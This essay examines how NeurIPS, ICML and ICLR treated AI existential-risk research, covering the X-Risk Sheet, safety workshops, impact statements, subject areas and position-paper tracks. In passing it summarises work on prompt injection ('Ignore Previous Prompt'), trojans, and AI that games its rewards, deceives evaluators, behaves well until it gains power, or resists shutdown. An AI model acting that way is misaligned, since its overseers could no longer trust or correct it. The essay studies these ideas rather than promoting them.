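
By this standard, some well-known alignment research does not clearly reduce risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of training language models on users' preferences, which can simply make the models cleverer because users prefer cleverer models. Christiano had presented learning from human feedback at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop in 2017. People who regarded AI as an existential risk therefore disagreed about which research reduced it, and a reviewer could take the danger seriously but still reject a paper's claim about catastrophe.

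Hendrycks and Mazeika condensed all this into a questionnaire of 15 items, the X-Risk Sheet.

| Part | Written answers | Boxes to tick if they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact | How the work reduces existential risk; its direct effects; its indirect effects; a future scenario in which it prevents a sudden, large loss of life | The findings are fragile; no practical system could greatly outperform humans at the task; the approach relies on human reliability; it costs a lot of capability or profit |
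| Balance of safety and capabilities | How the work improves safety more than capabilities; a way in which it could hasten the danger | It advances a usual capabilities task; it serves general goals such as prediction or planning; the skill goes with general intelligence in people; the safety gain comes through greater capability |
| Other | Clarifications and uncertainties | None |

Every tick counts against the work, although no single answer is decisive. The general goals in the second part include classification, efficiency, optimisation, generation and reasoning, which cover much of what NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish. Authors do best on the sheet if they can show that their method improves little besides safety, whereas in an ordinary submission they try to persuade reviewers that it will be widely useful.

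Authors can fill in much of the sheet without changing their experiments. For a paper on recognising medical scans unlike those in a model's training data, they could borrow most of the answers from Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose running example is anomaly detection. Detection reduces exposure to hazards, can trigger a safe shutdown, could reveal that a system is gaming its objective, and might one day expose deception. They would have to add a measurement of general accuracy if the paper lacked one, but the method and the scans would stay the same.

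That ease worried some people who shared the concern about existential risk. On the same forum, one commenter compared the sheets to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, when they have already decided what to do. After reading a sheet attached to a paper on forecasting, the commenter thought that, at that level of abstraction, one could find a scenario in which almost any AI paper helps. The commenter also thought widespread use would encourage "safetywashing", or presenting work as more relevant to safety than it is.

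ThomasW, a commenter who worked for Hendrycks, replied that people can exploit vague claims more easily than a questionnaire. Without the sheet, funders would still have been told that the forecasting paper was relevant to safety, and critics would have had nothing in writing to attack. This is a good defence of the sheet as a record of claims, but it does little to show that the claims would be true, which would depend on reviewers willing to challenge them. ThomasW also had reservations about putting the sheets in every conference paper, and preferred to require them only from researchers who claimed to work on safety or wanted money for it.

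### The papers and the winners

The organisers accepted more than 100 papers and gave ten best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a blog post by AE Studio, a software company that won one of the awards. ICLR's Safe Machine Learning workshop had accepted 35 papers in 2019. Authors submitted through Microsoft's CMT system, which does not publish reviews or rejected papers, so outsiders can't count the rejections or see how reviewers responded to the risk analyses.

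AE Studio's "Ignore Previous Prompt" won in the adversarial robustness category. It showed that people with little technical skill could type instructions that made a language model abandon its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. These practical security problems soon became familiar through ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days before the workshop. AE Studio writes in its post that it also pays close attention to the existential risk from misaligned general AI, but the attacks matter regardless of one's view of that risk.

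Another best-paper award went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, who studied penalties that discourage a learning agent from causing side effects while letting it finish its task. Their work is closer to the traditional concerns of alignment, since a powerful agent could do great harm while pursuing a harmless goal. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* describes the work purely as a technical contribution.

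*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, summarises 15 of the papers. Four are about attacks on models or ways around their safeguards, three about reinforcement learning, two about inputs unlike the training data, two about interpretability, and two about what alignment should mean. The remaining two cover a new formula for how performance grows with scale and a finding that reading a debate did not help people answer questions better. The newsletter's writers picked the papers that interested them most, so the proportions may not hold for the whole workshop. Most of these subjects would have fitted into the workshops of 2016 or 2019.

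The summaries mention a future general AI that deceives its makers only once, in connection with a paper on interpretability. Some researchers try to understand a network by generating images that strongly activate parts of it. The paper shows that someone can alter a network so that these images mislead. According to the summary, this might matter if an AI tried to hide something.

The panel was also more conventional than the one in 2015. The speakers in *Panel Discussion* (2022) were Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all academics who published regularly in machine learning and robotics, and none was a philosopher. At least some established researchers were therefore willing to take part despite the explicit invitation to discuss existential risk.

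### What the prize money shows

The Center for AI Safety gave awards to researchers who put an existential-risk analysis in the appendix of their paper, according to its staff in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). They give the workshop's budget as $110,000, including $100,000 for awards. This matches the announcement, although a budget is weaker evidence than a list of payments. They do not name the winners of the analysis awards or describe the winning analyses.

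Because the analysis went in an appendix, authors could compete for the prize money without changing their introduction, and they could easily delete the analysis if they later submitted the paper to a main track. If they kept it, reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR would not have to read it.

The awards are therefore a poor measure of acceptance of the framing. If all of the roughly 100 accepted papers had competed for the second $50,000, the average prize money per paper would have been about $500 for a few pages of writing. Some authors surely believed what they wrote, and some may have seen an easy chance of a prize. The entries show that researchers would write about existential risk when readers were sympathetic and prize money was available. A better test would be to check, a year later, whether authors kept the analysis when they submitted the same papers elsewhere without a reward.

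The Center, which sponsored the prizes, expected them to have only a small effect on research. Its staff did not think that entrants worked on significantly more relevant topics for the workshop than they would have otherwise, but they thought it plausible that writing an analysis, together with the usual influence of a workshop, would slightly shift what entrants studied afterwards.

The staff tried to estimate the value of that shift in years of work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, adjusting for relevance, seniority and how far in the future the work would happen. They made the same calculation for two other events at NeurIPS 2022, a competition to detect "trojans" (hidden triggers that make a network suddenly change its behaviour) and an informal evening meeting called a social.

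| Event | Budget | Estimated benefit (adjusted research years) | Benefit per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with $75,000 less in awards | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, removing three-quarters of the prize money would have reduced the benefit by less than a third, which would suggest that most people came for reasons other than the money. But the staff set the relation between spending and attendance partly by intuition, and took the crucial figures for changes in research from the beliefs of people in the field. They call this "not a robust method" for such an important quantity, and recommend comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of a control group. Until someone does so, the table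 is mainly evidence of what the Center believed, including that large prizes were an expensive way to reach researchers.

The Center for AI Safety's later choices are consistent with that belief. Its list of past projects includes only the 2022 edition of the workshop, while the socials continued. In 2023 it helped organise one at ICML and another at NeurIPS, each attended by roughly 300 researchers, according to its newsletter *AISN #28*.

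### Later workshops

From 2023, the subject spread across workshops with many different names. NeurIPS hosted Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research in 2023 and 2024, and Safe Generative AI in 2024. In 2024, ICML hosted Next Generation of AI Safety and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. It hosted Technical AI Governance in 2025. ICLR's 2026 programme included a workshop on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

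These titles show that organisers could choose from a much wider range of themes than in 2017, but they don't show how many organisers mentioned catastrophe in their calls for papers. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion, but researchers may attend a workshop on it because they want to make it work. People study the internals of neural networks to catch deceptive systems, to fix errors or out of curiosity. Social responsibility covers harms such as discrimination as well as loss of control.

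Any estimate of growth in safety workshops depends heavily on which workshops are counted in 2022. Of the 60 or so on the NeurIPS tracking sheet that year, only one had "safety" in its title. Another six had titles about trustworthiness, robustness, monitoring or distribution shift (a change in the data a model receives), so a broader count gives seven. The whole programme grew by 62 percent between 2022 and 2026, so the broad group would have needed more than 11 workshops in 2026 to increase its share. The narrow group would have needed only two, and one extra workshop is almost no evidence of growth.

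80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on existential risk from AI, states in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that safety research now appears regularly at major conferences such as NeurIPS. The workshop titles are consistent with this, but the statement is about safety research in general. It does not show that the conferences are receptive to arguments about extinction.

### Gatherings beside the conferences

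Researchers concerned about advanced AI also met outside the workshop programmes. The 2022 NeurIPS social on ML safety was an official event in a room provided by the conference. Anyone at the conference could come and meet researchers whose papers they had read. In the abstract for *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) wrote that safety and alignment become more important as systems grow more capable. They proposed topics such as "Concrete Threat Models" and AI governance, but did not mention existential risk.

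The research nonprofit FAR.AI organised its own larger meetings, called Alignment Workshops, and timed several to coincide with a conference in the same city. It held workshops in New Orleans during NeurIPS in December 2023, in Vienna during ICML in July 2024, in Singapore during ICLR in April 2025 and in San Diego around NeurIPS in December 2025.

Such meetings may have arisen because the subject had attracted more people than one workshop could serve, or because the conferences gave it too little room. The second explanation is weak for the first years, since NeurIPS accepted most workshop proposals in 2022, including the one that openly offered money for discussions of existential risk.

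NeurIPS received more than four times as many workshop proposals in 2026 as in 2022, so space was scarce for every subject. A team with a good proposal on catastrophic risk could easily have lost its place to one on protein design, and might then have organised its own event without having met any prejudice.

Researchers also had good reasons to hold independent meetings that did not depend on whether the conferences had space for them or welcomed them. The organisers can choose the participants, keep discussions private and spend time on policy or strategy without having to select papers. Holding the meeting next to a conference saves travel, because many of the guests are coming anyway. The Center for AI Safety also estimated that the socials cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop.

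## What the conferences' rules and subject areas say

A conference's programme chairs write rules for everyone who submits a paper, so their documents are better evidence of what the conference officially accepts than its workshops, which each have their own organisers. The documents are brief, though, and the chairs rarely explain why they chose a particular word or dropped it a year later.

### The broader impact statement of 2020

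In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", covering both good and bad outcomes (NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020)). The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

The requirement resembled a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues, who wanted peer reviewers to make authors discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits. The NeurIPS chairs gave a similar reason for the requirement, writing that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*).

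NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance on impact statements, so seven researchers wrote *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (Ashurst, Anderljung et al., 2020). They hoped that assessing impacts would, over time, give machine learning researchers more expertise in governing technology and better links with policymakers. The seven included Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe, who also took part in the alignment and cooperation workshops of those years. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, lists the guide among its publications. People who worried about long-term risk therefore took a close interest in the requirement, though that doesn't show that NeurIPS introduced it with such risks in mind.

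The wording did not exclude them, since "future societal consequences" sets no limit on how distant or severe the consequences may be. Someone submitting the invented paper on shutdown could have written that the method might help prevent a catastrophe, and someone submitting a paper on a more capable language model could have written that the model might bring one closer.

### What the authors wrote

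Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and classed 185 of them, or 10 percent, as opting out. The proportion was 25 percent for theory papers and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". In a separate survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

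They also counted 403 uses of "privacy", 641 of "bias" or "biases", 254 of "risk" and 202 of "safety". "Safety" therefore appeared in at most 11 percent of the statements, and may have referred to the safety of patients or pedestrians. "Future" occurred 398 times, but researchers also use that word for experiments they plan to do next.

Another team read a sample of 300 statements more closely and sorted them by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, bias came up in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment and interpretability in 10 percent each, and labour in 6 percent.

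Ashurst and colleagues do not report how many statements mention long-term, catastrophic or existential harm, and no such harm is among the themes they list from the smaller sample. Some statements may still have mentioned it. Their list of the 30 most frequent words about society ends with "safety", so "catastrophic" could have occurred 200 times without making the list. They published all the statements, so a simple search could give a rough count.

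Such a search would still miss authors who had the concern but wrote about something else. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, which won a best-paper award. The statement had room for almost any subject, and the team used it to discuss harms that most readers would recognise. Ashurst and colleagues describe its discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper's authors included Jack Clark, who had presented one of the five papers at ICLR's 2019 safety workshop that Krakovna classed as long-term, and Dario Amodei, who was about to help run the Cooperative AI workshop.

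Authors also had little reason to put effort into the statements, because NeurIPS set no standard of quality for them. Under the rules, a careful page on the loss of human control earned no more credit than two sentences on privacy. The 2020 statements are therefore better evidence of what came to mind when researchers had to write something quickly than of what they believed.

### The checklist of 2021

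In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2021), the next year's four programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. The chairs said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They took ideas, and sometimes exact wording, from an existing reproducibility checklist and from other bodies' ethics questions (NeurIPS (2021)). One of the chairs, Percy Liang, had spoken at the 2015 symposium on the same evening as Bostrom.

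The item on society was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS encouraged authors to write about impacts but no longer required them to.

The change from "positive and negative" to "negative" affected papers with an existential-risk framing because it removed the one place where NeurIPS had asked authors to describe benefits, such as reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Authors who thought their method did this could still say so in the introduction, but a reviewer might hold it against them. People working on more capable systems could use the new item to warn of the dangers, but they had a reason not to, since they would be warning about their own work.

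Space for such discussion also became tighter. NeurIPS raised the page limit from eight to nine to make room for it, but authors could use the extra page for anything, so a paragraph on long-term harm now took space they could have given to another experiment.

ICML still had impact statements in 2026. It required them for main-track papers but exempted position papers, on the grounds that a position paper should explain its own impact.

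### Ethics review

NeurIPS also tried out a separate ethics review in 2020, under Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, and expanded it in 2021 (NeurIPS (2021)). Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and people with expertise in ethics would then comment on it. Under the 2021 rules, the authors could reply to these comments, and the reviewers and the area chair took them into account. Only the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

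NeurIPS's rules for 2020 gave two examples of what might justify rejection: work that causes or worsens unfair bias, and work meant mainly to hurt people. Research that brings dangerous AI closer fits neither example. A team that improves an agent's long-term planning usually wants to make the agent useful, and any harm may depend on many later decisions by other people. A reviewer could still have flagged such a paper, because the examples were not meant as a complete list. But the reviewer would have had to persuade the chairs that a contested forecast of harm could justify rejection, as unfair bias could.

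### Safety as a subject area

When researchers submit a paper, they choose subject areas from a list. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2018) listed fairness and privacy under "Applications" but did not list safety. The NeurIPS (2019) list had no safety label either. NeurIPS (2020) added "AI Safety" when it created a tenth main area, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", and moved fairness and privacy into it.

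| Year | Wording at NeurIPS |
|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | No safety label |
| 2020 | "AI Safety", under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" |
| 2021 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning (e.g., AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability)" |
| 2022 | As in 2021, with "human-AI interaction" and "ethics" added to the examples |
| 2025 | "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", with "safety" as one of six examples |
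| 2026 | No safety label; the nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI" |

"Alignment" is in none of these labels. Researchers who worked on it had to choose a broader term, such as safety or reinforcement learning.

One practical effect of a subject-area label is to help show that a paper belongs at the conference. In 2018 and 2020, NeurIPS could reject a paper without review if it fell outside the listed subject areas. Authors who selected "AI Safety" in 2020 could therefore point to that listing if anyone objected that their subject was not machine learning.

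A paper's subject area also affects who reviews it. NeurIPS told authors in 2019 and 2020 that subject areas help the programme chairs find "the most appropriate reviewers". In 2019 the shutdown paper's primary area would probably have been "Reinforcement Learning" or "Decision and Control", and specialists in those subjects would have been the natural reviewers. In 2020 its primary area could have been "AI Safety", with reinforcement learning second, which would have improved its chance of getting a reviewer who had thought about why a system might resist shutdown.

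The subject-area label may not have improved the assignment of papers by much, because NeurIPS also used matching software and the label was only one influence among several. The area was also small and broad. Ashurst and colleagues count 77 accepted papers in 2020, 4 percent of the total, with social aspects as their primary area, including those on fairness and privacy. An area chair with knowledge of social aspects could easily have been an expert on discrimination in lending who had never read anything on loss of control. That person might be more sympathetic to work on existential risk than a specialist in reinforcement learning, or might think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

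By listing "AI Safety", the chairs recognised safety as a topic, but they did not necessarily accept existential risk as a reason to study it. The label fits a paper on keeping a factory robot away from its operators as well as one on a system that deceives its makers. The same list included "Quantitative Finance and Econometrics", which does not imply that the conference had an opinion of hedge funds.

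For the same reason, the loss of the label in 2026 is not a sign that the organisers turned against the subject. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, mostly without examples, and drops fairness, privacy and interpretability along with safety. The organisers also wrote that the list was not exhaustive. A drop in the number of safety papers after this change could result from the new categories, so counts by label may not be comparable across these years.

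### Position papers at ICML

Main-track reviewers expect a new method, theorem or experiment, which makes it harder to publish an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024. Its chair, Kiri Wagstaff, posted the call on a mailing list. The ten suggested subjects included "Concerns of the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community" (Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. Naming AGI safety made this a much more direct invitation than any of the NeurIPS labels.

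Wagstaff later posted six criteria. A paper had to state a position, support it, show that the topic mattered, be likely to start a useful discussion, be clear, and deal with the relevant literature. She added under the discussion criterion that "the reviewer need not agree with the stated position."

Suppose a paper argues that companies should not build systems able to resist shutdown until somebody knows how to prevent it. A reviewer who thinks such resistance is fanciful is not allowed to mark the paper down just for disagreeing with it, but can still find the evidence weak. The significance criterion leaves more room, because it covers the topic's timeliness and risks. Someone who expects dangerous systems in two hundred years, if ever, could honestly give the paper a low mark for significance. The rule therefore protects an author much less from reviewers who think the topic is unimportant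 than from those who disagree with the argument, and in arguments about existential risk the two objections are often the same.

ICML's call for 2025 no longer included the line about AGI safety. The chairs had rewritten much of the list, adding regulation and the ethics of deployment, so there is no reason to think they wanted to exclude the subject. They also added "Controversial topics are welcome". From that year, each paper needed a section on alternative views that answered at least one serious opposing position. For a paper on catastrophic risk, that could mean answering LeCun's argument that machines will lack the drives that make people dangerous.

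For 2026, ICML kept the sentence about disagreement but required a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". The broadest claims are hard to falsify. The claim that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction cannot be settled before such AI exists, and if it is right, nobody will survive to confirm it. Narrower claims are easier to test. For example, the claim that present safety tests will reveal whether a model resists shutdown would be false if models passed the tests and resisted anyway. ICML also asked authors to say who should do what about the problem, which suits papers with a definite policy proposal.

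### Position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS followed in 2025 with nearly the same criteria. It asked reviewers to judge whether a position deserved more exposure, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees" with it (NeurIPS (2025)). The organisers also asked how people could use machine learning for "positive or destructive ends" in fields such as government, medicine and the military. Their suggested subjects did not include AGI safety.

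The track received 657 submissions, and the chairs rejected 140 of them, or 21 percent, before review (Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). Some had unclear arguments, the wrong format or a title that did not fit the argument. Others were what the chairs called "semi-technical papers", written mainly to urge everyone to use the paper's new method. The track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that reached full consideration, or about 8 percent (NeurIPS (2025)). The main track accepted 24.5 percent of its submissions that year, according to a forum post (root (2025), *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*). At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 160 of its 657 submissions.

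The chairs had planned a small track to give each author more help reaching the public, and they acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores. About 35 percent of reviewers did not respond, and authors had to reply to reviews through a survey instead of a discussion. A rejection from this track in 2025 is therefore almost no evidence of hostility to a paper's subject.

In 2026 the chairs wanted acceptance rates closer to those of the other tracks, and they gave more weight to the quality of a paper's argument and less to whether it would start a discussion (NeurIPS (2026)). Their new call does not include a statement that reviewers need not agree with a paper, though they describe the track's aim as "pluralism" and ask authors to "invite discussion and refutation".

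One of the new criteria could have been written with catastrophic risk in mind, although the chairs don't mention it. Authors must base claims about machine learning systems on technical research, and the "urgency or importance" of a position does not excuse a weak argument for it (NeurIPS (2026)). This rules out arguing that the stakes are so high that a little evidence should be enough. The rule is still fair, because an author can argue that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify expensive precautions, provided the paper gives grounds for that estimate.

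The track received 969 submissions in 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in 2025. The chairs rejected 178 of them, or 18.4 percent, for breaking a new rule that people must write the papers substantially themselves, and asked for proof of compliance for another 123 (NeurIPS (2026)). They relied mostly on a commercial detector of machine-written text. Up to about three in ten submissions could therefore be rejected before any reviewer had considered their arguments, and anyone reporting an acceptance rate for 2026 will need to say whether it includes them.

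### Dangerous capabilities in the rules for 2026

By 2026 AI companies were testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before releasing them, and NeurIPS had renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets". Researchers who build such tests could reasonably submit them to this track, as they could before under the heading of benchmarks. The organisers also began requiring responsible-AI metadata in the track (NeurIPS (2026)). Metadata is structured information that accompanies a dataset, so researchers can meet the requirement by documenting their material, without taking a view about catastrophe.

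The main NeurIPS call for papers for 2026 and the calls for position papers at NeurIPS and ICML do not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control or extinction. The closest subject is the regulation of machine learning, which ICML suggests with licensing, evaluation and monitoring after deployment as examples. This subject is broad enough to include a proposal to license systems that might escape human control, as well as one to license software that reads X-rays.

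## Public reviews of papers that argue for catastrophic risk

In August 2022 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, posted the report *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on an online forum. He wrote it for people who knew machine learning but not the arguments about misaligned AI, and restated those arguments in terms of how developers train neural networks. He then turned the report into a paper with Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford. A blogger who reviewed the paper in 2023 wrote that a chair had rejected it as "too speculative". ICLR accepted a later version for its 2024 conference.

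This paper's content was the argument for the risk, so reviewers could not ignore the risk and score only the experiments, as they could with the hypothetical paper on shutdown.

### Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) imagine that a company builds AGI with today's methods, by training a network on a vast amount of data and then fine-tuning it with rewards. They argue that the system could be dangerous even if it passed every test.

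The argument starts from the premise that trainers reward behaviour that looks good to them, and that a system can look good without doing its job. For example, a robot trained to grasp a ball learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system that understood how people were evaluating it could deceive them like this deliberately, and only where they were unlikely to notice.

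The system could also form goals that carry over to situations outside its training. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. That was harmless, but a more capable system might carry over a goal slightly different from the one its trainers wanted. Ngo and colleagues worry most about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unprecedented situations.

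The last part of the argument, which resembles Omohundro's work on AI drives, is that a system with broad goals would have reason to seek power and resources. It would also have reason to behave well until it had them, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### The rejected version

The account of the rejection comes from *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* (2023), a review on the blog The Violet Hour. According to the blogger, the reviewers liked the paper but the chair vetoed it. The blogger was not one of the paper's authors, so this is second-hand evidence about one decision, and the post does not name the venue or give any scores. If the venue was NeurIPS or ICML, the reviews would be public only with the authors' consent.

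A chair who calls a paper "too speculative" may have found a gap in its argument or may think that arguments about future machines do not belong at a technical conference, and readers cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

The blogger's own criticisms are more specific. The blogger accepts that existing systems game their rewards and have goals of a sort, but doubts that they will acquire goals broad enough to threaten civilisation. Ngo and colleagues point out that humans evolved to seek the approval of people around them, and many now seek it from far larger numbers. The blogger replies that this is a single example and nobody knows exactly why it happened. In the blogger's view, an AI that runs Walmart might plan much as a human manager would without ever wanting to take over the world, just as someone who wants to be a good father needs some money but does not have an insatiable desire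 for it.

This objection is serious because the later steps of the argument depend on the disputed one. A system with modest goals has much less reason to seek great power. The authors could address the objection by looking for evidence about how the scope of a model's goals changes as it becomes more capable. The blogger still thought the paper was good and deserved serious academic discussion.

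### How the abstract changed

Ngo and colleagues also posted eight versions of the paper on arXiv, which does not require peer review, between August 2022 and May 2025. They made the wording of the main claim more cautious before ICLR and less cautious afterward.

| Version | How the opening summary describes the danger |
|---|---|
| Forum report, August 2022 | Without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for people |
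| Preprint, 1 September 2023 | Without substantial effort, AGIs "could learn" to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and their deployment might irreversibly undermine human control |
| ICLR paper, 2024 | It would be difficult to align AGIs with the properties described, and they might appear aligned when they are not |
| Preprint, 19 March 2024 | Without substantial effort, AGIs "could learn" to pursue goals in conflict with human interests |

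The ICLR abstract begins with what existing systems can do. It calls the paper a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems", which makes clear that the argument is speculative. It omits the sentence in the September 2023 abstract on how misaligned AGIs "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". Both abstracts describe deception, goals that outlast training and power-seeking in nearly the same words. A reader of the ICLR abstract alone would learn that AGI might be hard to align, but would have to infer why that could be catastrophic.

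The authors may have omitted the sentence in reply to the charge of speculation. It also announced a review of research directions, so they may instead have cut both topics to save space. ICLR lets authors revise the abstract during review, so they could also have made the change for a reviewer. They had not changed their minds about the danger, though. In the March 2024 preprint, which they posted after ICLR had accepted the paper, they again argued that AGIs could come into conflict with human interests.

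ICLR had no separate track for position papers, so this one competed with ordinary technical papers. Its acceptance is good evidence that a paper on the possible loss of human control could get into a main track without a new method or theorem, but weaker evidence that it would have been accepted with the stronger abstract.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Violet Hour's blogger also imagined a disaster that begins without any system having broad goals. Companies hand more and more work to AI systems whose aims differ slightly from what people intended, and the systems come to supervise one another. Broad goals emerge gradually, as competition pushes companies to hand control to unified AI systems that plan for the whole firm. People's share of resources shrinks, although no single machine has taken over.

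Two years later, ICML accepted a position paper about a similar danger. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part, and that this need will disappear once AI can replace people at lower cost. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

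They expect the effects to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People who resist lose out to competitors who go along. They conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction. They think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a workable plan to prevent it.

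*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) mentioned existential risk in its subtitle when it was announced on a forum. Its ICML title states outright that humanity faces an existential risk, a change in the opposite direction from the one in Ngo and colleagues' abstract. Titles in the position track usually state the paper's thesis, so the format encourages authors to be blunt about the danger.

Readers of the forum post also had objections. One wanted more concrete scenarios and more support for the empirical claims. The paper gives some real examples, such as rentier states, which live on income from resources instead of taxing their citizens, but the commenter wanted more. A co-author was sympathetic to much of the comment and added that the paper had not properly explained how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of an AI takeover. Both were already interested in existential risk, so the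 criticism did not come from hostility to the subject.

### Position papers with other priorities

The programme for the same ICML conference lists *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) as an Outstanding Position Paper, one of two that year according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICML2025 award winners* (2025). Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty criticise the field of AI safety for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks from cyberattacks or biology. They call these concerns "pressing" but want more attention to AI's effects on jobs, and they recommend support for workers during the transition.

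The paper by Hazra and colleagues and the one on gradual disempowerment both discuss what happens to a society when machines replace human labour, and ICML accepted both. The gradual disempowerment paper treats the loss of work as a step towards possible extinction, while Hazra and colleagues treat it as a serious problem in itself. The award shows that the judges admired the paper by Hazra and colleagues, but its evidence or writing may have influenced them as well as its priorities.

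Another ICML position paper from 2025 argues that researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". It describes AGI as a highly contested idea and lists six traps created by discussing it, including an illusion of consensus and support for bad science. It recommends that researchers set more specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. The criticism applies as much to people racing to build AGI as to people who fear it.

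ICML (2026) lists several more position papers relevant to the debate. Ted Fujimoto and a co-author, Benz, argue that a focus on future superintelligence may leave researchers unprepared for the immediate dangers of military AI. They want researchers to help lead arms control, partly because it has reduced catastrophic risks before. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani dispute a claim by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019. They fit an S-shaped curve to METR's data and find that the fastest growth is already over, but they say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves.

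That year's award for an outstanding position paper also went to critics of alignment work (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026). In *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for stopping a model from producing harmful output work equally well for political censorship. Their examples include Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's efforts to steer the answers of the chatbot Grok. Someone could accept this argument and still think that misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe, but they would have to concede that some of the proposed remedies have serious drawbacks.

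### Evidence and tests

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the "too speculative" objection at length in *AI Going Rogue?*, a review of academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject, they had 81, and at least two of the three authors read each one.

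Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assume that an AI's intelligence will grow ever faster, without addressing whether chips, money or research ideas could keep up. Others attach probabilities to events that have never happened. For example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that a certain type of AI agent could cut the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective.

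They are right that the figures are fragile. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, and a reader gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A reader who gives each step 50 percent gets 1.6 percent, so moderate disagreement about each step changes the result by a factor of about 17.

Probability estimates can still be useful because they show where readers disagree. When Joe Carlsmith drafted a long report arguing that power-seeking AI might be an existential risk, Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review it. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* contains the reviews of those who agreed to publication, Carlsmith's replies to some of their comments, and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Unlike conference reviewers, who score the whole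 paper, these reviewers had to say how likely they thought the conclusion was.

Peer review gives less support to claims of catastrophic risk than their authors sometimes suggest. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) calls an earlier paper by the same author the only peer-reviewed argument that existential risk from AI is likely, and says that professional computer scientists certified it as valid. Validity means that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The estimate of more than 35 percent also depends on the probability the author assigned to each assumption, and no reviewer had certified those probabilities.

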